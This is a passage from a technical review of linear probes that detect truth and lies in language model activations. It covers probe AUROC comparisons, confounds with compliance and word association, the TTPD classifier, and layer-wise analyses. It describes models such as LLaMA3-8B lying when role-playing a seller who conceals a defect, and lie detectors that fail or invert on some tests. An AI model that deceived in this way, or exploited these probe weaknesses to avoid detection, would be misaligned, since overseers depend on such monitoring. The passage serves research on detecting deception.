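- Goldowsky-Dill SD: one contrast, between "yes" and "no" as replies to "Are you being deceptive?"

They also trained a new probe of their own. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, in that order:

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.982 / 0.956 / 0.592 | 0.621 / 0.906 / 0.001 | 0.070 / 0.050 / 0.514 |
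| Marks/Bürger Lie | 1.000 / 0.836 / 0.999 | 0.791 / 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.035 / 0.044 |
| Zou RepE | 0.588 / 0.870 / 0.302 | 1.000 / 0.601 / 1.000 | 0.069 / 0.000 / 0.026 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 / 0.370 / 0.526 | 0.747 / 0.179 / 0.883 | 0.170 / 0.074 / 0.285 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.720 / 0.471 / 0.788 | 0.640 / 0.974 / 0.935 | 0.393 / 0.113 / 0.795 |
| Cooney DYL | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.993 / 0.799 / 1.000 | 0.141 / 0.625 / 0.990 |
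| Cundy DolusChat | 0.639 / 0.679 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.032 / 0.989 / 0.355 |
| MacDiarmid CP | 0.791 / 0.558 / 0.257 | 1.000 / 0.995 / 0.001 | 0.046 / 0.492 / 0.970 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | 0.643 / 0.573 / 0.476 | 0.000 / 0.160 / 0.382 | 0.956 / 0.082 / 0.551 |
| New probe | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.993 | 1.000 / 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.988 / 1.000 |

The first column is encouraging for probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements. In five of six cases, the two Marks/Bürger probes ranked the true answers well above the false ones, including on Llama, which gave the true answers a probability of only about 1%. The exception is the plain-text version on Gemma 4. However, the prompt also states the correct answer to each question before the model replies, so a probe might respond to the agreement between that answer and the reply, though this would still be different from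 likelihood.

On compliance, however, eight of the nine existing probes scored below 0.5 on Llama, and most were close to a full reversal. The training data may explain this result for Marks/Bürger Lie. Every item asks the model to state a fact, so only a true statement complies with the request. Negation doesn't separate truth from compliance, because "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is both true and an acceptable reply.

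That can't be why the plain-text version fails, since its training data contain no requests. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that the models themselves link dishonesty to disobedience, because their makers train them to be honest and to follow instructions. Alternatively, the probe may detect correct responses rather than true statements. It would then also reverse if an answer in the wrong format counts as a wrong answer to the task.

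The persona-belief scores are erratic. Marks/Bürger Lie got every pair wrong on Gemma 3 (AUROC 0) and every pair right on Gemma 4 (AUROC 1). The items appear to differ only in the name and the numbers, so a single feature of the prompt could decide almost all of them. These scores are therefore less informative than they would be on 100 unrelated statements.

### A probe trained against compliance

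Training on negated statements helps separate truth from association, and the new probe uses the same approach to separate truth from compliance. Its training data include affirmative and negated statements, with chemical symbols added as a topic, as well as forced-opposite questions. In these, the system prompt might say "No matter the question, always answer with No", followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as the true answer, although it disobeys the instruction and the models give it less than 1% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

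The three formats have equal weight. If we count a true reply to "Please state a fact" as compliant, truth and compliance disagree in one third of the items, so their correlation is $1-2/3=1/3$ instead of 1. A probe that follows compliance now gets that third of its training data wrong.

Von Klinski and colleagues say its near-perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove these confounds. Their other dataset, a harder test, has 8,916 replies from the three models to 1,486 questions. The models answered either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as a normal assistant.

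In the original replies, the system prompt reveals the label, because only the characters give false answers. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, where the true answer is unlikely and out of character. On Llama, this reduced Cooney DYL's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.328 and Goldowsky-Dill RepE's from 0.862 to 0.438, while the new probe's fell only from 0.980 to 0.976. The new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988 on the two Gemma models.

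Von Klinski and colleagues take this as evidence that the confounds at least partly explain why other probes fail with such characters. The new probe's improvement supports this explanation, but the existing probes' scores fit it less well. On Llama, the Cundy DolusChat probe had an AUROC of 0.032 on compliance but 0.901 with the characters' prompts. On Gemma 4, the Cooney DYL probe passed all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 with the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that further confounds are likely.

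A comparison of intermediate versions shows that the position where the activation is read matters as well as the training data. With the characters' prompts, the plain Marks/Bürger probe reached 0.607 on Llama. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised this to 0.898. Adding the chat format made almost no difference, and the forced-opposite questions raised the score to about 0.975. On the compliance test, only the forced-opposite questions helped much, raising the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000.

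### Why a next-token predictor might encode truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a model trained only to predict text might represent more than likelihood. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that notices the first claim is false can therefore predict the next one better.

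They studied this with an artificial language. Each text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from a set of $A$ attributes.

Consider the prediction of $y'$ when $A$ is very large. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores whether $y$ was correct can do no better than give $g(x')$ a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest evenly. Its expected loss is

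$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{A}=H_2(\rho)+(1-\rho)\log A$$

where $H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$. A model that checks $y$ knows which kind of text it is reading. In a true text it predicts $g(x')$ with certainty and loses nothing, and in a false one it loses $\log A$, which gives an average of $(1-\rho)\log A$. Representing truth therefore saves exactly $H_2(\rho)$. With logarithms to base 2, that is 1 bit when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% of them are.

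Even a transformer with a single layer can learn to do this. In the simplest version, it recalls the correct attribute for $x$ and compares it with the $y$ it has read. The sum that it passes on contains

$$\zeta=-\alpha_1e_x+\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta_1u_{g(x)}-\beta_2u_y$$

where the vectors $e$ stand for subjects, the vectors $u$ for attributes, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs, and the coefficients are positive. If $y$ is correct, the terms cancel in pairs. With all coefficients equal to 1, $\zeta$ has length 0 for a correct attribute and length 2 for a wrong one.

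Layer normalization then divides the whole activation by its length. A true first half leaves a short activation, so the division enlarges what remains, including the model's memory of the second fact, and the prediction becomes more confident. A false first half leaves a longer activation, so the same memory ends up smaller and the prediction is less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a linear probe can separate true from false texts with the normalization, but none can without it.

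In a version where the model learned all its parameters, with 512 subjects and 99% true texts, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps. A linear truth signal appeared suddenly after about 7,500 steps. Around the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute in false texts. Small transformers trained on pairs of English factual statements went through the same two phases.

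Some evidence from real models fits the theory. When a factual statement followed two false sentences instead of two true ones, the probability LLaMA3-8B gave to the correct ending fell by a factor of about 4.5. Adding a multiple of the mass-mean truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise it again.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 articles in which annotators had labeled each event for factuality. About 2.1% of the events had a label they count as "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had such a label about twice as often as chance predicts. But the label means that the text presents an event as certainly not having happened, so an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place would count. The figures may therefore show that negative statements cluster, rather than false ones.

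Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one possible route to a truth encoding, and probably not the only one. Their artificial texts have a single relation and no negation, so a statement is true exactly when its subject and attribute belong together, and the correct attribute is the one that the training data give most often for that subject. The mechanism therefore explains how a next-token predictor could acquire a linear signal for association, and why that signal would be useful. If the texts included negated sentences, the match between subject and attribute would no longer show by itself whether the writer is reliable, and the predictor would benefit from combining it with the polarity of the sentence. The experiments don't test whether training would produce that combination.

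## Are there two truth directions, one of them tied to polarity?

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues argue that the truth of a statement shifts its activation along two directions. The general truth direction, $t_G$, separates true statements from false ones, with or without "not". The polarity-sensitive truth direction, $t_P$, also separates them, but the two sides swap for statements that contain "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, which would explain why it fails on negated ones.

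The idea resembles Marks and Tegmark's two-feature account. Bürger and colleagues went further by fitting both directions to several topics together, testing them on a held-out topic, and building a classifier from the result.

### The model and the data

Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The model approximates the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

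$$a_{ij}\approx\mu_i+\tau_{ij}\,t_G+\tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean activation of the dataset. The affirmative and negated statements about a topic count as two datasets with separate means, so $\mu_i$ absorbs the topic, the sentence template and any overall effect of the word "not".

Ordinary least squares finds the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that make the squared distance between the actual and the approximated activations as small as possible. If true and false statements are equally common in every dataset, and every dataset contributes equally, the solution is simple. Let $\delta_{\text{aff}}$ be the mean activation of the true affirmative statements minus that of the false ones, averaged over the topics, and let $\delta_{\text{neg}}$ be the same for negated statements. Then

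$$t_G=\tfrac14(\delta_{\text{aff}}+\delta_{\text{neg}}),\qquad t_P=\tfrac14(\delta_{\text{aff}}-\delta_{\text{neg}})$$

The two-direction model will always fit a single topic, because two vectors can always reproduce two differences of means. It can be tested only when the same two vectors have to fit several topics.

Bürger and colleagues used 3,167 affirmative statements on six topics: the locations of cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols ("Indium has the symbol As"), classes of animals ("The giant anteater is a fish"), the home countries of inventors, and scientific facts. Each topic also had negated versions of its statements. The topics range in size from 164 statements about animals to 1,496 about cities, so the training data included the same number from each. Most of the results are for layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, at the last token of the statement.

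They fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Along $t_G$, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning that true negated statements almost always scored below false ones. Because these results hold on unseen topics, neither direction is just a feature of cities or of Spanish words.

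### When a probe trained on affirmative statements inverts

The argument from the two-feature account carries over, with $t_G$ as the stable feature and $t_P$ as the flipping one. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction $2(t_G+t_P)$, while true and false negated statements differ by $2(t_G-t_P)$. Leaving out the factors of 2, the gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is

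$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2$$

Because the mixed terms cancel, the two directions don't need to be perpendicular. The probe still works if the stable direction is longer and inverts if the flipping direction is longer.

How well the probe ranks the statements also depends on how widely the activations scatter around their means. The table below assumes that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular and that the scatter is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The last three columns give the resulting AUROC.

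| Length of $t_G$ | Length of $t_P$ | Product | Affirmative training, affirmative test | Affirmative training, negated test | Balanced training, either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +3 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The score on affirmative statements is the same in all three rows, so a researcher who tests only on such statements can't tell which case applies.

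Balanced training removes $t_P$ from the probe's direction and leaves $2t_G$. If $t_P$ is long, as in the last row, the balanced probe does worse on affirmative statements than the probe trained on them alone, because it no longer uses $t_P$, which is a reliable signal for those statements.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a clear inversion in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If the two directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.56 times as long as $t_G$, and a probe trained on affirmative statements should invert on negated ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while $t_G$ reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The assumptions behind the table imply about 0.19 for the probe and 0.87 for $t_G$ on negated statements. The derivation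 gets the inversion right but not its size, so at least one of the simplifying assumptions doesn't hold.

LLaMA3-8B seems to be near the middle row. Its affirmative direction did not accurately separate true from false negated statements, but Bürger and colleagues don't describe a reversal. Poulis and colleagues found that $t_G$ and $t_P$ explain about equal shares of the truth-related variance at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not at other layers.

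### Polarity or association?

The product $\tau p$ is +1 for true affirmative statements and for false negated ones. In the city data, these are exactly the statements with a strong association between city and country. Replacing $\tau p$ in the model with a variable for association would therefore give the same $t_P$. We can't tell from these data whether $t_P$ is a truth direction that reverses with polarity or an association direction that is unaffected by "not".

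Association is also the flipping feature that Marks and Tegmark suggested for the two city sets. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* replicated the finding of a shared subspace for truth and polarity on a Llama-2 model. One of the directions it found separates city statements by whether the version without "not" is true.

A third possibility is that the model first works out whether "The city of Paris is in France" is true and only then applies the "not". $t_P$ would then represent the truth of the claim before negation rather than mere association, but the city data can't distinguish between these two either.

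Bürger and colleagues projected the activations for number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", onto both directions. They found that true and false comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. They conclude that LLaMA3-8B doesn't treat every statement as either affirmative or negated. This is also why they describe the subspace by $t_G$ and $t_P$ instead of by one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones.

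But the comparisons contain no "not", so they are affirmative by the paper's definition. With $p=+1$, the model predicts that they separate along $t_P$ as well. The same prediction follows if $t_P$ represents the truth of a claim before negation, since these claims are also true or false. Only the association account predicts the result without further assumptions, because fifty-one isn't more closely associated with smaller numbers than with larger ones.

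This favors association but isn't conclusive, because comparing two numbers is a different task from recalling where a city is, and a model might represent the results in different places. Negated comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is not larger than sixty-seven", would be a further test because they add polarity without adding association.

Researchers also debate whether $t_P$ is a feature in its own right. Up to sign, $\tau p$ is the exclusive or (XOR) of truth and polarity, so it depends on whether the two agree. In the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks discusses experiments in which linear probes could read the XOR of two features from LLaMA-2-13B, even when the XOR had no obvious use. He points out that this could make probes fail even without an ordinary confound. If every training sentence lacks "not", truth and the XOR of truth with "not"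 coincide, and the probe may learn the XOR instead of truth.

Commenters on the post suggested that many XORs are side effects. A model may represent truth slightly differently when "not" is present, and a probe can detect the difference. They expected these side effects to be much weaker than the basic features. In a similar experiment on another model, one commenter got over 90% accuracy for the basic features but no more than 75% for their XOR.

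By this standard, $t_P$ is too strong to be a side effect. It is about as long as $t_G$ in LLaMA3-8B and apparently longer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Another commenter proposed that the XOR with "not" might be what a model needs to handle negation. If association is the basic feature, however, truth is the XOR of association and polarity, up to sign, and the model has to compute $t_G$ rather than $t_P$.

### How much of the truth signal lies in two dimensions?

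Bürger and colleagues used principal component analysis to estimate how many directions the truth signal spans. They subtracted each dataset's mean activation, averaged the results separately for true and false statements, and applied the analysis to these averages. With affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With both affirmative and negated statements, the first two components together explained more than 60%, and each of the others explained much less. The first component was nearly parallel to $t_G$ (cosine 0.98) and the second to $t_P$ (0.97). Adding German translations and other sentence types did not produce a third large component.

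Two components would explain much less than 60% of the variance if the truth directions were unrelated. Six topics in two polarities make twelve datasets. After centering, the averages of the true and false statements in each dataset are mirror images of each other, so all the averages together span at most twelve dimensions. If every dataset had its own truth direction, all perpendicular and equally long, two components would explain only 2/12 of the variance, or 17%. The 60% is therefore good evidence that topics share their truth directions, but up to 40% of the truth-related variance lies outside these two components.

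The same two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the original activations. The rest comes from topic, wording and everything else the model represents. The directions can still be just as useful for classification, because a small shift between two groups can separate them perfectly if each group varies little along the direction of the shift.

When $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular and both polarities are equally common, the first component follows the longer vector, which is $t_G$ in LLaMA3-8B and $t_P$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini presents a related method as a way to find $t_P$ without polarity labels. He applied it to the differences within true–false pairs of both polarities, and the leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. The method seems to work for this model, but it would put $t_G$ first in any model where $t_G$ is longer.

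Some of the remaining signal is specific to individual topics. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations of the city statements, another linear direction could still separate true statements from false ones. A direction learned this way from affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics. A probe trained on one topic can therefore rely on features that are useless elsewhere, which is why the fit weights topics equally.

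They found a similar two-dimensional pattern in five other models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Despite the paper's title, they claim only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional. They leave open whether other kinds of statements would reveal more dimensions, and whether those would differ between models.

### The TTPD classifier

Bürger and colleagues turned these findings into a classifier called TTPD, for "Training of Truth and Polarity Direction". Training has four steps:

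1. Fit $t_G$ on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, as described above.
2. Use logistic regression to find a polarity direction $v$ that points from negated to affirmative statements.
3. Project each training activation onto $t_G$ and $v$, so that two numbers describe each statement.
4. Train a logistic regression on these two numbers to predict whether the statement is true.

The probability that a new statement with activation $a$ is true is then

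$$\sigma\big(w_1\,t_G\cdot a+w_2\,v\cdot a+c\big)$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ come from the last step. Despite the similar names, $v$ is different from $t_P$. It indicates whether a sentence is negated, regardless of its truth. TTPD needs $v$ because a new statement comes without a dataset mean to subtract. Affirmative and negated statements lie at slightly different positions along $t_G$, so they need different thresholds, and the term with $v$ provides the adjustment. TTPD uses $t_P$ only to keep it out of $t_G$ during the fit.

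Not every later implementation computes the same direction. Bürger and colleagues predict the activation from the labels, which leads to differences of means. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, describe a version that predicts the label from the activation instead:

$$\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the centered activations and $y$ contains the labels. The inverse matrix corrects for correlations between activation entries, much as in the corrected mass-mean probe, so $\theta$ can point in a different direction from $t_G$. Results for "TTPD" in different papers are therefore not always comparable.

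### Unseen topics and the threshold

Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with logistic regression, a mass-mean probe and CCS. They gave the mass-mean probe a learned threshold to make the comparison fair. All four methods trained on both affirmative and negated statements. The table shows their accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated training runs:

| Method | Unseen topics | Unambiguous role-play replies | Honest replies despite an incentive to lie |
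|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 | 82 ± 5 |
| Mass-mean | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 0 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 | 62 ± 17 |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 | 77 ± 22 |

On unseen topics, TTPD did slightly worse than logistic regression, which has no separate step for polarity. TTPD was more accurate and more stable on the two sets of number comparisons. It scored 98% and 99%, while logistic regression scored 90% and 92% and varied by 11 to 15 percentage points between training runs. TTPD's accuracy was only a few points lower on German statements than on English ones.

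Many of TTPD's errors came from the threshold. When cities were the unseen topic, $t_G$ ranked all the true statements above the false ones (an AUROC of 1.0), yet TTPD misclassified about 200 statements, all of them false. The same kind of error occurred with negated statements about cities and Spanish words. For statements about inventors, however, $t_G$ itself did not accurately separate true from false. One example is "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", which the dataset labels true.

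The polarity term in TTPD therefore solves only part of the problem it was meant to solve. It can correct for the presence of "not", but it can't correct for a shift that comes with a new topic.

A direction can have an AUROC near 1 and still make many errors when the rate of false alarms must be very low. *Social Priors* fitted $t_G$ on Qwen3-32B with the same method and found an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones. It then used the direction, without refitting it, to score 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models. The median AUROC was 0.96, but with a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, the median share of true statements that passed was 50%. With a threshold that let through 5% of false statements, it was 76%.

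### Lies in role-play

The third column of the table comes from a test on lies that the model itself produced. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct plays a real estate agent who has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. In the matching scenario, the house has no such problem and the agent has no incentive to lie. The researchers generated four replies to each of 52 such prompts, 208 in total, and read the activation at the end of each.

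This is a harder test for a probe than statements about cities. The agent may deny any problem with bugs in both scenarios, and only the prompt determines whether the denial is true. A feature that tracks associations between the words in the reply can't separate these cases. The probes were trained only on short factual statements, so TTPD's 94% accuracy is impressive.

The first author sorted the replies by hand. He counted 55 as unambiguously truthful, 49 as unambiguous lies, 23 as ambiguous but truthful and 18 as ambiguous lies. The other 63 were unclear or didn't fit the scenario. The headline accuracy covers only the 104 unambiguous replies, which are half of the total. TTPD classified 59% of the ambiguous lies correctly, compared with 68% for logistic regression.

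On unambiguous replies, logistic regression recognized 91% of the truthful replies but only 57% of the lies, with a standard deviation of 26 points between training runs. TTPD recognized 97% of the truthful replies and 91% of the lies. The two kinds of reply separated almost perfectly along $t_G$, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with 0.86 along the direction from logistic regression. Most of TTPD's few errors were lies that it classified as true, again because of the threshold.

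The standard deviations cover only the variation from the choice of training data, not the uncertainty from the small number of replies. With 104 replies, an accuracy of 94% has a sampling error of more than two percentage points, and TTPD's lead over the mass-mean probe amounts to three or four replies. Bürger and colleagues' abstract on the NeurIPS website, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, gives only 82% accuracy for these lies. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the difference suggests that the result is sensitive to details of the method or the sorting.

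A more serious concern is that a probe might detect the incentive to lie instead of the lie. The model lied in most of the scenarios with an incentive and was honest in those without one, so incentives and lies nearly coincide. Bürger and colleagues therefore tested the probes on honest replies from scenarios with an incentive. A probe that responded only to the incentive would classify these replies as lies and score near 0%. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly on average, and the mass-mean probe classified all of them correctly.

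However, there were only six such replies. A probe that guessed would get at least five of them right about 11% of the time, and Bürger and colleagues advise caution. The six replies are also the main evidence against a second confound. Judging by the published examples, the prompts with an incentive tend to mention a defect, such as termites or a faulty washing machine, and the others don't, so a probe could be responding to the mention of a defect.

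### What does the second direction add?

On balanced data, the mass-mean probe finds the same direction as TTPD without any polarity labels, so TTPD's success doesn't by itself show that a probe must account for polarity explicitly. The only remaining difference is the term with $v$, which added 1.7 percentage points on unseen topics and 3.3 on role-play replies.

Bao and colleagues reached a similar view from their own tests. On questions about a given passage, TTPD's scores for Llama-3.1-8B had much the same distribution and calibration as a mass-mean probe's, so they left TTPD out of their main experiments. They also expected TTPD to have less advantage in more capable models, where a truth direction found using affirmative statements tends to work for negated ones too.

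Much of the gain over earlier probes therefore probably comes from the balanced training data. The published role-play comparison can't show how much, because it includes no probe trained only on affirmative statements.

Balance doesn't explain the gap between TTPD and logistic regression on role-play, since both used the same data. Bürger and colleagues suspect that logistic regression does worse because it learns the direction and the threshold at the same time, whereas TTPD learns the direction first. The mass-mean probe also learns the direction first, and it did almost as well as TTPD, which fits this explanation. The result would also fit if averaging were a more robust way to find a direction than searching for the weights that best separate the training data.

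*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers some support for the second view. It trained logistic regression on activations from Gemma-2-9B with different amounts of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the internal features that received the most weight changed a great deal. Many directions can separate the same training data, and they may not perform equally well on new data. Fitting $t_G$ doesn't require choosing a penalty.

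How much this matters seems to depend on the model. Long and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained TTPD and logistic regression probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on fourteen other datasets. On Gemma-2-9B, TTPD's accuracy was stable from layer 21 onwards, while logistic regression's fluctuated more from layer to layer.

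A classifier could also make more use of $t_P$ than TTPD does. If it knew the polarity of a statement, it could add the score along $t_P$ for affirmative statements and subtract it for negated ones:

$$t_G\cdot(a-\mu)+p\;t_P\cdot(a-\mu)$$

In the last row of the earlier table, where $t_P$ is twice as long as $t_G$, this would raise the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.999 for both polarities. No linear probe can do this, because the sign in front of $t_P$ has to change with the statement's polarity. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear classifier might do better, and note that in Gemma-7B, using $t_P$ as well would allow much higher accuracy. But if $t_P$ represents association, such a classifier would still partly judge "The city of Toronto is in the United States" by how well the two names go together.

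## Does the failure on negation come from the probe, the layer or the model?

A probe trained on affirmative statements might fail on negated ones for any of three reasons. The probe may have learned association even though the activations also encode whether negated statements are true. The activations may come from a layer where the model has not yet combined the fact with the "not". Or the model may never combine them properly, in which case a better probe would not help at any layer.

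Experiments since 2025 have tried to fix the failure on negation by changing the probe's training data, the layer or the model, and each change works in some cases. The type of classifier matters much less.

### Four kinds of probe, one result

Bao and colleagues compared four kinds of probe: logistic regression, the mass-mean probe, a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, they trained the probes on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated ones. They used the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

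They also checked whether a probe could produce a truth direction by itself. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the four probes reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the signal comes from the model's training, but it could still reflect association rather than truth, because a model with random weights hasn't learned any associations either.

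All four probes had the same training data, so any of them could have learned association rather than truth, and their agreement doesn't rule out the probe as the cause of the failure. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Bürger and colleagues found that training on both polarities was enough to get good results on unseen topics.

The test may also make the probes look worse than they are. As in Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment, each negated statement repeats a fact from the training set with the opposite label, so any memorization lowers the probe's score. Negated statements from a different topic would avoid this problem.

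### Probing every layer

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer instead of choosing one. They used four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and nine tasks:

| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | one fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
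| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany (shortened) |
| F3 | a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | a count over five cities | as F3, with a longer list |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | as F4, for two countries at once |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
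| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

F0 and F1 are Marks and Tegmark's city sets. In the arithmetic tasks, false equations are off by 1 to 10. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token, trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest. For negation, the important comparison is between F0 and F1.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the F0 probe was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On F1, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but worked well in the middle layers.

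Poulis and colleagues then fitted the general truth direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ at each layer, and measured how much of the truth-related variance each explains. If the two directions are perpendicular, these shares are roughly proportional to their squared lengths. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is then

$$\cos(\delta_{\text{aff}},\delta_{\text{neg}})\approx\frac{s_G-s_P}{s_G+s_P}$$

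where $s_G$ and $s_P$ are the shares. The last column of this table is calculated in this way:

| Layer | Share of $t_G$ | Share of $t_P$ | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 | larger than that of $t_P$ | declining | above 0 |

At layer 7, $t_P$ is almost twice as long as $t_G$, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should invert on negated ones, and it did. According to the derivation with $t_G$ and $t_P$, the inversion should end where the two are equally long, near layer 12. It ended shortly before that layer.

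Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes in early layers mainly capture sentence polarity, and that the model has not yet computed truth there. They see Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the computation that happened to be visible at the layer Bürger's team chose. In the middle layers, $t_G$ becomes dominant and $t_P$ weakens.

"Polarity" is a misleading name for what the early probes capture. Every statement in F1 contains "not", so a probe that only detected "not" would have an AUROC of about 0.5 there, but the early probes have an AUROC of 0. Either association or the truth of the claim before negation would explain this inversion.

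It is harder to tell whether the model has any general truth signal at layer 7. If the fit used Bürger and colleagues' twelve datasets and each had its own unrelated truth direction, their average would still explain about 1/12 of the variance, or 0.08. A share of 0.10 is only slightly higher, so even a better probe may find very little at that layer. Training a probe on F0 and F1 together at each layer would test this directly.

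The usual rule for choosing a layer, which Bao and colleagues took from Bürger and colleagues, can make the problem worse. It picks the layer with the highest ratio of the variance between true and false statements to the variance within each group. For affirmative statements alone, the difference between the group means is $2(t_G+t_P)$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the squared length of this difference is $4(|t_G|^2+|t_P|^2)$, so a long $t_P$ raises the ratio as much as a long $t_G$. Poulis and colleagues also found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks.

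The evidence for a transition is strong in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Poulis and colleagues report variance shares only for this model. Bürger and colleagues found two dimensions in five other models, and nobody has shown that all of those cases were transitional too. The largest model in the layer-by-layer study has about 9 billion parameters.

### The same sequence in an older model

Marks and Tegmark had already described such a sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for cities and neg_cities. The two axes then became perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. In the two-feature model, this corresponds to the cosine moving from near −1 through 0 towards +1. Marks and Tegmark plotted the perpendicular arrangement at layer 12 of 40, which is 30% of the way through the model. Layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B is 38% of the way through.

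Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across model sizes with comparisons of numbers. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for larger_than and smaller_than, and in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. They suggest that models develop more general features as they get larger, and perhaps also as a text passes through the layers of a single model.

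These number comparisons contain no "not", so the sequence isn't unique to negation. It could occur wherever a simple feature, such as which number is larger, becomes available before the model has combined it with the rest of the sentence.

However, if the axes rotate with depth, models of different sizes may differ because the researchers probed them at different stages of the rotation. Marks and Tegmark report that their general results didn't depend on which middle layer they chose. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, since the arrangement of the city sets did change with the layer.

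### Does it take a capable model?

Bao and colleagues hold that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. They took activations from one layer of each model and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5:

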